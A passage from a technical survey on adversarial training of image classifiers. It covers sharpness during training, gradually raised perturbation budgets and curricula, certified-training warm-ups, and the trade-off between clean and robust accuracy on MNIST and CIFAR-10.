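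The theorem does capture one real effect, which is that an attack moves examples closer to the decision boundary, where the logistic loss curves most. Since s(z) is p(1 − p) written in terms of the margin, this is the same effect of confidence that complicates the CIFAR-10 measurements.

### Sharpness that rises and then falls

Feng and Paudice followed the sharpness throughout training instead of measuring it at the end. They took 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes and used all of them for every update, with a constant learning rate and squared-error loss. They compared standard training with adversarial training at 2/255, 3/255 and 4/255 on four architectures:

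- a fully connected network with two hidden layers;
- a small convolutional network;
- a residual network;
- a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

Under standard training, the sharpness rose and then hovered around 2/η, except in the fully connected network at a learning rate of 0.005. Under adversarial training, it also rose at first, but then began to oscillate and drifted down to values well below 2/η. The pattern was the same with FGSM and PGD, with l2 attacks, on SVHN, and with 600 or 800 images instead of 1,000. Only the control with random changes to the images, described earlier, showed no decline.

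The adversarial loss began to oscillate at about the same time as the sharpness, while continuing to fall overall. This is surprising if the sharpness is well below 2/η, because a gradient step on a fixed smooth loss always lowers the loss as long as the curvature along the step stays below that limit. The measured sharpness probably misses some of the instability because the Hessian is computed on fixed examples, which leaves out the effect of the changing worst-case inputs. A smaller part of the gap may come from how often the sharpness was measured. Feng and Paudice searched for the most curved direction only every 100 updates and used the last known direction in between, which can underestimate the sharpness.

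### A model with two weights

To explain the decline, Feng and Paudice adapted a model that Ahn and colleagues had used to study the edge of stability. The model has weights a and b and predicts b(a + z) for an input z. It trains on a single example, z = 0 with target 0, using the Huber loss, which is ½s² when the error s is between −1 and 1, and |s| − ½ otherwise.

Without an attacker, any point with a = 0 or b = 0 has zero loss. Training starts with a large b and reaches small errors after a few updates, where gradient descent follows

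a ← (1 − ηb²)a and b ← (1 − ηa²)b

At a = 0 the sharpness is b². If b² is above 2/η, a oscillates around 0 with growing amplitude, and each swing makes b smaller. Eventually b² drops below 2/η, the oscillations die out and b stops changing. The sharpness therefore ends just below 2/η, which is a simple example of the edge of stability.

An attacker with budget ε can move the input z to either side of zero, so for positive b the largest possible error is b(|a| + ε). Setting a to zero no longer removes the error, and b keeps shrinking until it reaches zero. The sharpness at b = 0 is (|a| + ε)², which is unrelated to the limit set by the learning rate.

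Proposition 5.1 assumes that b² − a² starts somewhat above 2/η, that η is small enough for the given budget, and that the weights never land exactly on a non-smooth point. Under these assumptions, the final sharpness in standard training is at most 2/η and at least 2/η minus a constant. In adversarial training, it is at most a constant times (η + ε²).

Applying the updates with η = 0.1, starting from a = 2 and b = 5, gives approximately:

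| | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit 2/η | 20 | 20 |
| Final a | 0 | 0 |
| Final b | 4.4 | 0 |
| Final sharpness | 19.3 | 0.25 |

In the attacked run, a also goes to zero, so the final sharpness is ε². This is far below the sharpness of standard training, but it grows with the budget.

The model's main weakness is its single example. When b is zero, the model gives the same output for every input, and this does not increase the loss because the only target is 0. A network that must distinguish classes cannot reduce its curvature this way without losing accuracy. Feng and Paudice leave the search for a general mechanism to future work.

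### Whether the results conflict

The two sets of measurements put standard training at opposite ends. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues it has the lowest sharpness, and in those by Feng and Paudice the highest. Both cover budgets of 2/255 and 4/255 on CIFAR-10, so the size of the budget alone cannot account for the difference. Almost everything else in the designs differs:

| | Liu and colleagues | Feng and Paudice |
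|---|---|---|
| Training images | all of CIFAR-10 | 1,000, from four classes |
| Loss | cross-entropy | squared error |
| Updates | random batches, with momentum | full batch |
| Learning rate | falls from 0.1 to 0.001 | constant |
| Attack in training | PGD, 10 steps | FGSM or PGD |
| Measurement | final weights | throughout training |
| Main comparison | between budgets | with standard training and 2/η |

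The loss function is the most likely reason for the reversal. Squared error has the same curvature with respect to the network's output however well the network fits, so the sharpness of standard training can stay at 2/η. Cross-entropy flattens as the network becomes confident, which lowers sharpness most in standard training. The falling learning rate also matters, because each tenfold cut raises the limit 2/η tenfold and allows sharper solutions.

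The results are therefore compatible, but each shows that the other does not hold in general. The loss does not always become sharper with a larger budget or flatter with adversarial training.

An experiment could settle the matter by training one network on the same images at budgets from zero to 16/255, once with each loss function and once with each kind of update. It should compare the runs at equal training loss as well as at the end. It should also measure the curvature of the adversarial loss itself, by running a fresh attack at each of three nearby weight settings:

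[ Lε(θ + hv) − 2Lε(θ) + Lε(θ − hv) ] / h²

As h shrinks, this quantity approaches a fixed value for a smooth loss but grows like J/h at a corner where the slope jumps by J. Measuring it would show whether the adversarial loss is strongly curved or has corners, which the fixed-example Hessian cannot show.

Neither result would explain runs that stay at chance level. In the earlier model with θ = ab, the sharpness at the saddle, on the side where the loss falls, is about 0.5 in standard training and 0.2 at a budget of 0.6. The surface is therefore flatter at the larger budget, where escape is slower. High sharpness is a plausible cause only for runs that diverge or keep moving.

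### Flat minima and test robustness

Sharpness is also a disputed explanation for why robust accuracy is lower on test images than on training images. Long adversarial training often leads to robust overfitting, in which the adversarial loss keeps falling on the training images but rises on the test images. The loss surfaces for the two sets differ slightly, so the weights that minimise one loss do not quite minimise the other. In a flat minimum, this mismatch should raise the test loss only slightly.

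Stutz and colleagues measured flatness as the increase in adversarial loss when they changed the weights by an amount proportional to the size of each layer's weights, which makes the measure independent of the weights' scale. They ran the attack again after each change so that the adversarial examples matched the new weights. One version of the measure averages the increase over ten random changes of up to half the size of each layer's weights, and the other searches for the most harmful change within a much smaller range.

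Across many variants of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, flatter minima correlated with lower adversarial loss on test images (0.85 for the average measure of flatness and 0.54 for the worst-case measure). The largest Hessian eigenvalue did not correlate with robustness.

The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent. Lower flatness values mean flatter minima. Early stopping means keeping the best model found during the run.

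| Training | Test | Training images | Average flatness | Worst-case flatness | Test, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at 8/255 | 37.2 | 89.3 | 1.21 | 6.48 | 45.4 |
| PGD at 9/255 | 39.1 | 88.9 | 1.33 | 5.84 | 46.2 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 45.7 | 56.9 | 0.35 | 2.68 | 46.4 |
| Entropy-SGD | 41.4 | 53.9 | 0.28 | 1.80 | 43.1 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 51.1 | 56.8 | 0.32 | 1.20 | 51.1 |

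Adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2020, optimises directly for flat minima. It perturbs both the inputs and the weights to raise the loss, and trains the network to withstand these perturbations. In the comparison by Stutz and colleagues, it improved final test robustness by 8.5 percentage points over PGD training. With early stopping the advantage shrank to one point, so most of the gain came from avoiding robust overfitting.

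Flatness alone is not enough for robustness. Entropy-SGD, an optimiser that favours wide valleys, found the flattest minimum in the table on the average measure, yet with early stopping it produced a less robust network than ordinary PGD training did. Networks at the flat minima also had much lower robust accuracy on the training images. Flatness may therefore partly reflect how closely a network has fitted its training data, and its correlation with robustness does not show that flatness causes robustness.

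These findings concern networks that reached a low adversarial loss on their training images but generalised poorly. The runs that fail at large budgets have a high loss on the training images, so a flatter minimum would not address their main problem. The comparison covers only one change in budget, from 8/255 to 9/255, and the two flatness measures moved in opposite directions.

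## Raising the budget gradually

An experimenter can test whether a failed run missed better weights by keeping the network, data and target budget the same and changing only the starting point or the route to the target budget. If the new run produces a model that withstands strong attacks at that budget, the original run missed better weights. If the new run also fails, better weights may still exist, because another starting point or route might have found them.

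### From 0.3 to 0.4 on MNIST

Shaeiri and colleagues ran this test on MNIST, where training from random weights had failed at a budget of 0.4. They trained the same small convolutional network at 0.3 for 30 epochs, then continued at 0.4 for five more with the same optimiser settings. The resulting model had 98% clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy against 200 steps of PGD was 94% at 0.3 and 90% at 0.4. The failed runs had lasted 30 epochs, so the five extra epochs are unlikely to explain the difference. The training loss also fell when they raised the budget from 0.35 to 0.45.

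Starting from a network trained on clean images did not help. But in the same paper, raising the budget from zero by 0.01 per epoch, a method called iterative adversarial training, reached 91% at 0.4. Since that run also begins with almost unaltered images, the size of the jump in budget probably matters more than the clean start. A network trained on clean images can rely on faint patterns that an attacker with a budget of 0.4 can reverse. A small increase in the budget lets the attacker reverse only the faintest of them, so the network can build on the rest. The comparison isn't exact, because the clean network had five epochs to learn these patterns and the gradual run spent only about one epoch near zero.

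Shaeiri and colleagues investigated why five epochs were enough by plotting the adversarial loss at the old budget of 0.3 along the straight line between the weights before and after those epochs. The loss stayed low and fell slightly, so training may have moved only through weights that were already robust at 0.3. As usual with such plots, the evidence is limited because training does not follow the straight line.

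On CIFAR-10, raising the perturbation budget in a single jump from 8/255 to 16/255 or 32/255 lowered the training loss. Shaeiri and colleagues also tried raising it gradually, using several linear and exponential schedules, but the models either had poor robust accuracy or overfitted.

They attacked the MNIST model in many other ways, including ten random restarts, 100 million random perturbations per image, a gradient-free attack, and adversarial examples made on the network trained at 0.3. None of these lowered its accuracy much further. However, the model trained at 0.5, where robustness is impossible, passed the same checks, so passing them is weak evidence of robustness. Liu and colleagues provide stronger evidence that a good solution exists at 0.4. Their LeNet, trained with a rising budget, still classified 83% of test images correctly under Square Attack.

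### Why a small early budget helps

In the two-weight version of the earlier toy model, a ramp can speed up escape from a poor starting point. The model's output is θx with θ = ab, and training has to leave the saddle at a = b = 0. Near the saddle, each update multiplies both weights by about 1 + η(1 − ε)/2, so they grow fastest when the budget ε is small.

The table gives the approximate number of updates needed to move the weights from 0.001 and −0.001 to 0.1 and −0.1 at η = 0.1. The ramp raises the budget linearly from zero to the target over 200 updates.

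| Target budget | Constant budget | Ramp |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 233 | 114 |
| 0.9 | 924 | 134 |

When the budget is raised gradually, the weights escape before it reaches its target, so the target hardly affects how long the escape takes. With a constant budget, the escape takes four times as long at 0.9 as at 0.6.

Raising the budget gradually does not help if no useful solution exists at the target budget. If the target were 1.2, the weights would leave the saddle during the ramp, but their product would return to zero once the budget passed 1, because a constant answer is best above that value.

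The same reasoning may explain why the narrow LeNets learned at a budget of 0.4 only when the budget rose gradually. At a small budget, shutting neurons off helps a network little, so it can learn useful features before the benefit of doing so grows. Nobody has checked this by counting the dead neurons in these runs.

### Linear and cosine schedules

Liu and colleagues borrowed the idea from learning-rate warm-up. They tested two formulas for the budget at epoch d of a period lasting D epochs:

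linear: ε(d) = ε_min + (ε_max − ε_min) · d/D

cosine: ε(d) = ε_min + ½(ε_max − ε_min) · (1 − cos(πd/D))

Training clips the budget to between zero and the target, so setting ε_max above the target makes the budget reach the target before the period ends and stay there.

For MNIST, Liu and colleagues used a target of 0.4, a period of 100 epochs and ε_min = 0. They set ε_max to 0.8 for the linear schedule and 0.6 for the cosine one, which gives these budgets:

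| Epoch | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Cosine | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

The linear schedule reaches the target at epoch 50 and the cosine schedule at about epoch 61, so both leave well over a third of the training at the full budget. On CIFAR-10, the target was 8/255 and ε_max was 16/255, so both schedules reached the target halfway through the period.

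The ramp adds no computation and can reduce it on MNIST, where the attack takes ε/0.01 + 10 steps. If the step count is set from the current budget, the linear schedule averages 40 steps per attack, compared with 50 at a constant ε of 0.4.

### The effect of combining models

Liu and colleagues' full method, periodic adversarial scheduling, adds restarts and ensembling to the gradual increase in budget. On CIFAR-10, it divides 200 epochs into periods of 100, 50 and 50. It restarts both the learning rate and the budget at the start of each period and saves a model at the end. It then combines the three models' predictions.

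They also ran the restarts and the combination with a constant budget, so the two effects can be separated. The table shows their error rates converted to percentage accuracies. VGG is a convolutional network without the shortcut connections of ResNet-18.

| Network and budget | Models | Schedule | Clean | PGD | AutoPGD | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 0.4 | one | constant | 98.4 | 91.4 | 84.8 | 80.4 |
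| | one | linear | 98.9 | 93.3 | 86.1 | 83.0 |
| VGG, 8/255 | one | constant | 71.8 | 43.8 | 41.8 | 45.6 |
| | one | linear | 76.4 | 43.9 | 42.3 | 46.3 |
| | three | constant | 71.7 | 45.8 | 44.6 | 47.2 |
| | three | linear | 78.1 | 47.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |
| ResNet-18, 8/255 | one | constant | 81.4 | 45.0 | 42.7 | 49.4 |
| | one | linear | 81.5 | 46.5 | 44.3 | 50.3 |
| | three | constant | 79.0 | 51.0 | 49.7 | 53.2 |
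| | three | linear | 79.7 | 51.4 | 50.3 | 53.5 |

The cosine schedule's robust accuracies are within half a percentage point of the linear ones.

For ResNet-18, the schedule alone raises accuracy under AutoPGD by 1.6 points, and the restarts with three models raise it by 7.0. Adding the schedule to the three models raises accuracy by only another 0.6 points, so most of the full method's improvement comes from the restarts and the three models. Using three models also triples the computation for each prediction.

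Part of that 7-point gain may come from avoiding robust overfitting. The single models were taken at the end of 200 epochs, when robustness on test images may already have declined, while two of the three combined models were taken earlier in training. Liu and colleagues did not report an early-stopped single model, which would have been a fairer comparison.

On MNIST, the schedule raised LeNet's robust accuracy under Square Attack by 2.5 points, well above the variation between runs. The 1.3-point gain under AutoPGD was smaller than the variation between runs. These runs used the learning rate that worked best at a constant budget, so they show the schedule's smallest benefit. The schedule helps more at learning rates and widths where networks can learn with it but fail to learn at a constant budget.

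Liu and colleagues write that their schedules beat a constant budget in every case, but their results include a small exception. Under AutoPGD with a different loss, a single VGG had 41.1% accuracy when trained with the cosine schedule and 41.4% with the constant budget. For VGG, the schedule mainly improves clean accuracy.

### Stopping the attack early

Training can also begin with easier adversarial examples while the budget stays at its full value. Sitawarin and colleagues limit how difficult an altered image may be and relax the limit as training proceeds. Ordering examples from easy to hard in this way is called curriculum learning. Their curriculum loss is

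max { ℓ(x + δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and ψ(x + δ) ≤ λ }

where ψ measures difficulty and λ is the current limit. In the version called P-SAT, ψ is the highest probability on any wrong class minus the probability on the right one. It runs from −1 for a confident right answer to 1 for a confident wrong one, and is zero on the decision boundary. PGD stops as soon as ψ exceeds λ. When λ reaches 1, the limit has no effect and the loss becomes the ordinary adversarial loss.

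With two classes, the rule caps the loss. If p is the probability assigned to the correct class, then ψ = 1 − 2p, so ψ ≤ λ means p is at least (1 − λ)/2. The attacker can raise the loss to at most −log((1 − λ)/2), which is 0.69 at λ = 0, 1.39 at λ = 0.5 and 3.00 at λ = 0.9. In practice, the last attack step can overshoot the cap. With more classes, stopping early only approximates the curriculum loss.

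Unlike a budget schedule, this method adjusts the perturbation size for each image. The attack stops early on an image that the network misclassifies easily, but may use the whole budget on one that the network classifies confidently. Sitawarin and colleagues found that the average perturbation size on CIFAR-10 grew during training, so the method acts like a budget ramp with a separate speed for each image.

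A second version, H-SAT, measures the difficulty of each image by the curvature of its loss. At every attack step, it perturbs only the fraction λ of the batch with the lowest estimated curvature. Curvature is an imperfect measure because it is low for confident answers, whether right or wrong. H-SAT also needs about 50% more computation than ordinary adversarial training, whereas P-SAT needs slightly less.

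The clearest result comes from MNIST at a budget of 0.45, where ordinary training had produced a constant classifier. Under AutoAttack, P-SAT reached 58.5% robust accuracy and H-SAT reached 54.1%. DAT, an earlier method that stops the attack once it is close enough to a maximum, reached 65.7%. All three had about 98% clean accuracy, so there were good weights that ordinary training had not found.

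P-SAT used the unrestricted attack only for the last 10 of its 70 epochs on MNIST, after the learning rate had dropped to a thousandth of its initial value, so most of what the network learned must have come from the easier examples.

However, training on easier examples does not guarantee robustness. CAT, a method that adapts the budget to each image, had 99.4% clean accuracy in the same experiment but 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its attack is designed to move images only as far as the decision boundary, so training never moves on to the full adversarial loss. CAT also softens the training labels, and Sitawarin and colleagues think this is probably why its robustness to PGD was false.

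### Curriculum results on photographs

The evidence from larger images is mixed. Each cell in this table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack, both in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | Imagenette, 16/255 | Imagenette, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.7 / 23.8 | 41.7 / 15.2 | 49.1 / 28.0 | 42.6 / 21.1 |
| H-SAT | 64.3 / 23.2 | 49.9 / 13.4 | 69.1 / 35.5 | 47.5 / 27.8 |
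| P-SAT | 67.0 / 22.4 | 52.6 / 12.2 | 72.2 / 31.3 | 62.2 / 20.0 |
| DAT | 57.3 / 18.9 | 31.2 / 14.4 | 66.2 / 30.3 | 52.5 / 24.5 |

On Imagenette at 16/255, all three curriculum methods improve both clean and robust accuracy, and H-SAT raises robust accuracy by more than seven points. Ordinary training had therefore left this kind of network less accurate than it could be at this budget. On CIFAR-10, none of the methods improves robust accuracy at either budget. P-SAT and H-SAT gain clean accuracy there but lose some robustness, so the CIFAR-10 results are not evidence that ordinary training had missed a more robust solution.

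Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the benefit to a smoother loss surface. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, both of their methods reached flatter minima than ordinary training, but this made little difference to generalisation. The gap between training and test robustness was 2.4 points for ordinary training, 2.3 for P-SAT and 2.1 for H-SAT, with overlapping confidence intervals. The measurements also do little to explain the MNIST run at 0.45, where the difficulty was learning anything at all.

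### A budget for each image

Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, combine a low-budget phase with individual budgets. They train for 80 epochs at 4/255, citing Liu and colleagues' finding that large budgets make early gradients small. For the last 30 epochs, image i gets the budget

εᵢ = (8/255) · exp(α · dᵢ)

where dᵢ is the probability on the right class minus the highest probability on any wrong class, measured on the unaltered image. For ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, they set α to 0.58, so budgets can range from about 4.5/255 for a confident mistake to 14.3/255 for a confident right answer. They argue that an image near the decision boundary needs only a small change to become a useful training example, while a secure one needs a larger change.

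Their tests with a wide 34-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 show what each part contributes. With α = 0.1, all budgets lie between 7.2/255 and 8.8/255, so that run approximates a low-budget phase followed by ordinary training at 8/255. Robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 8/255 | 86.2 | 51.9 |
| 4/255, then nearly equal budgets (α = 0.1) | 88.9 | 51.7 |
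| Individual budgets from the start | 84.4 | 53.9 |
| 4/255, then individual budgets (α = 0.58) | 86.9 | 54.2 |

Starting at 4/255 raises clean accuracy by about 2.5 points, whichever budgets follow, but hardly changes robust accuracy. Giving each image its own budget adds about two points of robust accuracy. Part of this gain could come simply from larger budgets, since every correctly classified image gets more than 8/255. Testing this would require giving all images the same higher budget in the last 30 epochs, and Fakorede and colleagues report no such run.

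At 8/255, training already works with a constant budget, but adding a low-budget phase makes the resulting model perform better on unaltered images. These results cannot show whether the same phase would prevent training from failing at 16/255 or above.

### Changing what the network should answer

Some methods change the training objective as well as raising the budget gradually. Addepalli and colleagues designed Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training for perturbations large enough to change what a person (the "oracle") sees in the picture. The method raises the budget during training and, once the budget is large, uses two kinds of update. In some updates, the attack penalises visible change, so that the picture should still show its original class. In others, the method uses an ordinary attack but softens the training target by mixing the network's prediction on the original image with its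 prediction on a perturbed one.

Addepalli and colleagues report better robustness than ordinary PGD training and TRADES on CIFAR-10, at 16/255 and at 8/255. The higher accuracy at 16/255 shows that better weights existed, but the gradual increase may not be why training found them, because the softened targets and the restricted attack also changed what the network learned.

### Ramps in certified training

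Certified training depends more heavily on budget ramps than adversarial training does. It trains the network to lower an upper bound on the loss that any attack within the budget could cause, instead of running attacks. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) computes this bound by replacing each pixel with the range of values the attacker could give it and passing these ranges through the network layer by layer.

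A large budget causes trouble at the start of training, when the weights are still random. If every input to a neuron can vary by r in either direction, its weighted sum can vary by r times the sum of the absolute weights. For 784 inputs and random weights with the usual variance of 2/784, that sum of absolute weights is about 32. A budget of 0.1 on MNIST can therefore become a range of about 3 in either direction after one layer, several times the neuron's typical output on a digit. Further layers widen the ranges again, and the resulting bound gives almost no information about what an attacker could actually do.

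Gowal and colleagues therefore begin with standard training and raise the budget linearly from zero while shifting the objective's emphasis from the clean loss to the bound. The network can then learn weights that keep the ranges narrow before the budget reaches its full size.

Long ramps make certified robust training slow. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, traced the need for them to bounds that explode at the initial weights and an imbalance between active and inactive ReLUs. They changed the initialisation, added batch normalisation to every layer and penalised loose bounds during the ramp. With these changes, 160 epochs were enough on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, whereas earlier recipes had needed hundreds or thousands.

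The finding supports the view that raising the budget gradually partly compensates for a bad starting point. It does not transfer directly to PGD training, where the loss is computed on actual altered images and so does not explode as ranges accumulate through the network. A network that needs a gradual increase for certified training may therefore not need one for PGD.

### Large models and more data

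The evidence for budget warm-up comes mainly from small networks and modest datasets. Liu and colleagues' clearest example of warm-up rescuing training that otherwise failed used narrow LeNets on MNIST. The largest network Fakorede and colleagues tested was the wide 34-layer one, trained without additional images. These experiments don't show whether warm-up still helps a much larger model with far more data.

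There are reasons to expect less benefit from a ramp. Extra width seems to make good weights easier to find even at a constant budget, so a very wide network may not need one. More images should mainly narrow the gap between training and test robustness, which is a different problem from leaving a poor starting point. However, the wide residual network trained without difficulty at 8/255 and still gained clean accuracy from the low-budget phase.

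The leading models on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 ranking do not settle the question either, because the ranking tests them at 8/255, where training with a constant budget already works. Their scores therefore do not show what a large model would need at 16/255, even if it were trained on many extra images. A direct test would train the same large network on the same enlarged dataset at 16/255, once with a constant budget and once with a ramp, with equal numbers of updates and a separately tuned learning rate for each.

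## Clean accuracy against robust accuracy

Raising the perturbation budget usually lowers clean accuracy, even when training succeeds. Researchers call this the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and it has three possible sources. The best robust classifier may have lower clean accuracy than the best standard one, even with unlimited data and computation. A classifier that is good at both may exist, but the training set may be too small to identify it. Or the data may be sufficient, but the optimiser may fail to find the better weights. Changing the training schedule or the starting weights mainly helps with this third problem, so how much clean accuracy it can recover depends on how much of the drop comes from optimisation.

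### One reliable feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One reliable feature equals the label with probability p and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and a small mean, +μ for the positive class and −μ for the negative.

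With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and μ = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. A standard classifier therefore relies mostly on the weak features. An l-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.06 can shift each of them by 2μ, after which their average has the wrong sign 99.87% of the time. The same budget cannot change the sign of the reliable feature, which is always −1 or +1.

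Their theorem limits the robust accuracy of a classifier with clean error δ to δp/(1 − p) at any budget of 2μ or more. With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature has clean and robust accuracies of 95%.

To prove the theorem, let e be the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs whose reliable feature is wrong, and e′ its error rate on the others. Then

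clean error = (1 − p)e + pe′

If the attacker reverses the weak features of an input whose reliable feature is right, the result looks like an unaltered input of the other class whose reliable feature is wrong. The classifier gives the true label only if it makes an error on such inputs, which happens at rate e. The same argument for the remaining inputs gives

robust accuracy ≤ pe + (1 − p)e′

Since p is at least one half, this is at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error.

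The theorem covers budgets of 2μ and above, but the best robust classifier for this task can also be calculated at smaller budgets. It follows the reliable feature unless the weak ones contradict it strongly enough, and the evidence it requires from them grows with the budget. For the numbers above, its accuracies in per cent are:

| Budget | 0 | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99.95 | 99.89 | 98.54 | 95.00 |
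| Robust accuracy at that budget | 99.95 | 97.87 | 95.05 | 95.00 |

Clean accuracy falls here even though the classifier is the best possible one at every budget. Neither more data nor a better optimiser would prevent this.

Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish fives from sevens on MNIST. The standard classifier used even pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one used only pixels above a certain correlation. However, standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels gave better robustness than adversarial training. So adversarial training did not find the most robust classifier available, even for a linear model.

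### Errors near the decision boundary

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that an attacker can push across its decision boundary within the budget.

In one example, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label alternates from one interval of length ε to the next. A classifier that gets every label right has no clean error, but its robust error is 100% because every input lies within ε of a boundary. A constant classifier has no boundary, so its robust error equals its clean error, which is 50%.

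This split is the basis of TRADES, in which a weight sets the strength of the penalty for changed predictions. Zhang and colleagues varied that weight for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255:

| Weight on the penalty | 0.1 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 91.3 | 87.0 | 81.7 |
| Robust accuracy (PGD) | 26.5 | 44.7 | 50.6 |

Increasing the weight from 0.1 to 1 raises robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 4. Increasing it from 1 to 5 raises robust accuracy by only 6 more points and lowers clean accuracy by another 5. On MNIST at a budget of 0.1, increasing the weight from 0.1 to 5 raises robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowers clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

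These values describe what one method achieves, not the best possible combinations of clean and robust accuracy. With a weight of 1, a wide residual network trained with TRADES had 88.6% clean accuracy and 49.1% robust accuracy against 20 steps of PGD. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained model had 87.3% and 47.0%. Since TRADES did better on both, the PGD-trained model had not reached the limit of the trade-off. This does not show that poor optimisation caused the gap, because TRADES also changes the objective.

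### Too few training images

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, object that the usual perturbations of photographs are meant to be imperceptible. People can therefore classify both the original and the altered images, which shows that an accurate and robust classifier exists. Tsipras and colleagues had answered a similar objection by noting that people are less accurate than machine-learning models on some benchmarks. Part of the models' advantage may come from features that people ignore and an attacker can change.

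Raghunathan and colleagues show that a trade-off can arise from limited data alone. They use linear regression with noiseless targets, in which the true weights have no error on clean or altered inputs. When several sets of weights fit the training data exactly, they choose the set with the smallest l2 norm.

Suppose the first two true weights are 1 and 0, and the only training input is (0, 0, 1). This input determines the third weight but not the first two, so the smallest-norm solution sets both to zero. Adding the input (1, 1, 0), with its correct target of 1, requires the first two weights to sum to 1, and the smallest-norm solution then sets each to 0.5. This moves the first weight closer to its true value but makes the second, which was already correct, wrong.

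Which change matters more depends on how much each coordinate varies in the test data. If the first has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 10, the added example changes the average squared error from

1·1² + 10·0² = 1 to 1·0.5² + 10·0.5² = 2.75

The additional example was correct, but it made the predictions worse. A further example, (1, −1, 0) with target 1, would determine both weights and remove the error. Like the first of these examples, the altered inputs in adversarial training can rule out a simple solution that worked well without providing enough information to identify the true one.

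To test this on CIFAR-10, they trained a wide 40-layer network on subsets of different sizes. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by less as the number of labelled images grew. All the networks classified almost 100% of their training images correctly, with and without an attack, so a failure to fit the training data cannot explain the lost test accuracy. But the budgets were small, because the network could not fit altered images at budgets above 2/255. At 1/255, with the full dataset, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy only from 94.6% to 94.2%.

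Tsipras and colleagues had found the opposite trend. With few training examples, adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, but with more, the standard model overtook the robust one. Both trends are possible in theory. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues that, under a weak attack, the gap first grows with the amount of data and then disappears. Under an attack strong enough to change the true answer, the gap remains even with infinite data. Results at 1/255 or 2/255 therefore do not show that more data would remove the trade-off at 16/255.

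### Learning from additional images

Robust self-training trains a standard network on labelled images, uses that network's predictions to label additional images, and then trains a robust network on both sets. For noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the robust model's robust error equals its clean error, which is no higher than the standard model's.

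They tested the method on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with 500,000 additional images. Robust accuracy in the table is against PGD.

| Training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| PGD | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| PGD with additional images | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| TRADES | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| TRADES with additional images | 89.7 | 63.1 |

The additional images raise both accuracies for both methods. With PGD, they recover more than half of the clean accuracy lost relative to standard training. This comparison slightly overstates the recovery, because the same images also raise the clean accuracy of standard training, to 96.4%. The figures for standard and PGD training match those published by Mądry and colleagues, so differences between training recipes may account for part of the improvement.

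The leading scores on RobustBench have also risen. In 2022, Xing and colleagues reported a best robust accuracy of 66.6% on CIFAR-10, while the 2024 leader, trained with synthetic images, reaches 73.71%. Its clean accuracy of 93.68% is within two points of the standard network in the table, so a network can be robust at 8/255 and still keep most of the clean accuracy that PGD training loses there. The 2024 model differs from the earlier ones in more than its data, so its score alone does not measure the effect of additional images.

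Training against some kinds of attack does not reduce clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image. Its accuracy under such changes was 73.9%, compared with 0.2% for standard training, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher, at 95.0% compared with 94.6%. Unlike many l-infinity perturbations, moderate rotations and shifts resemble differences between ordinary photographs, which may be why learning to resist them also helps on clean images.

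### Robust classifiers that are hard to learn

Yang and colleagues measured the distances between classes in image datasets and found them large enough for a classifier with perfect robust accuracy to exist at the usual budgets. The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is unavoidable in Tsipras and colleagues' task, where the classes overlap, but the same need not be true of photographs. Yang and colleagues also built proof-of-concept networks with high clean and robust accuracy on some of the datasets. This suggests that neural networks can represent such classifiers, but not that ordinary training can find them.

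*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) gives a theoretical reason why learning a robust classifier can be hard. Its theorem concerns a family of tasks, each with a classifier that has 100% robust accuracy. For each task, a learning algorithm can find a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy, because the last of the d input coordinates always has the same sign as the label.

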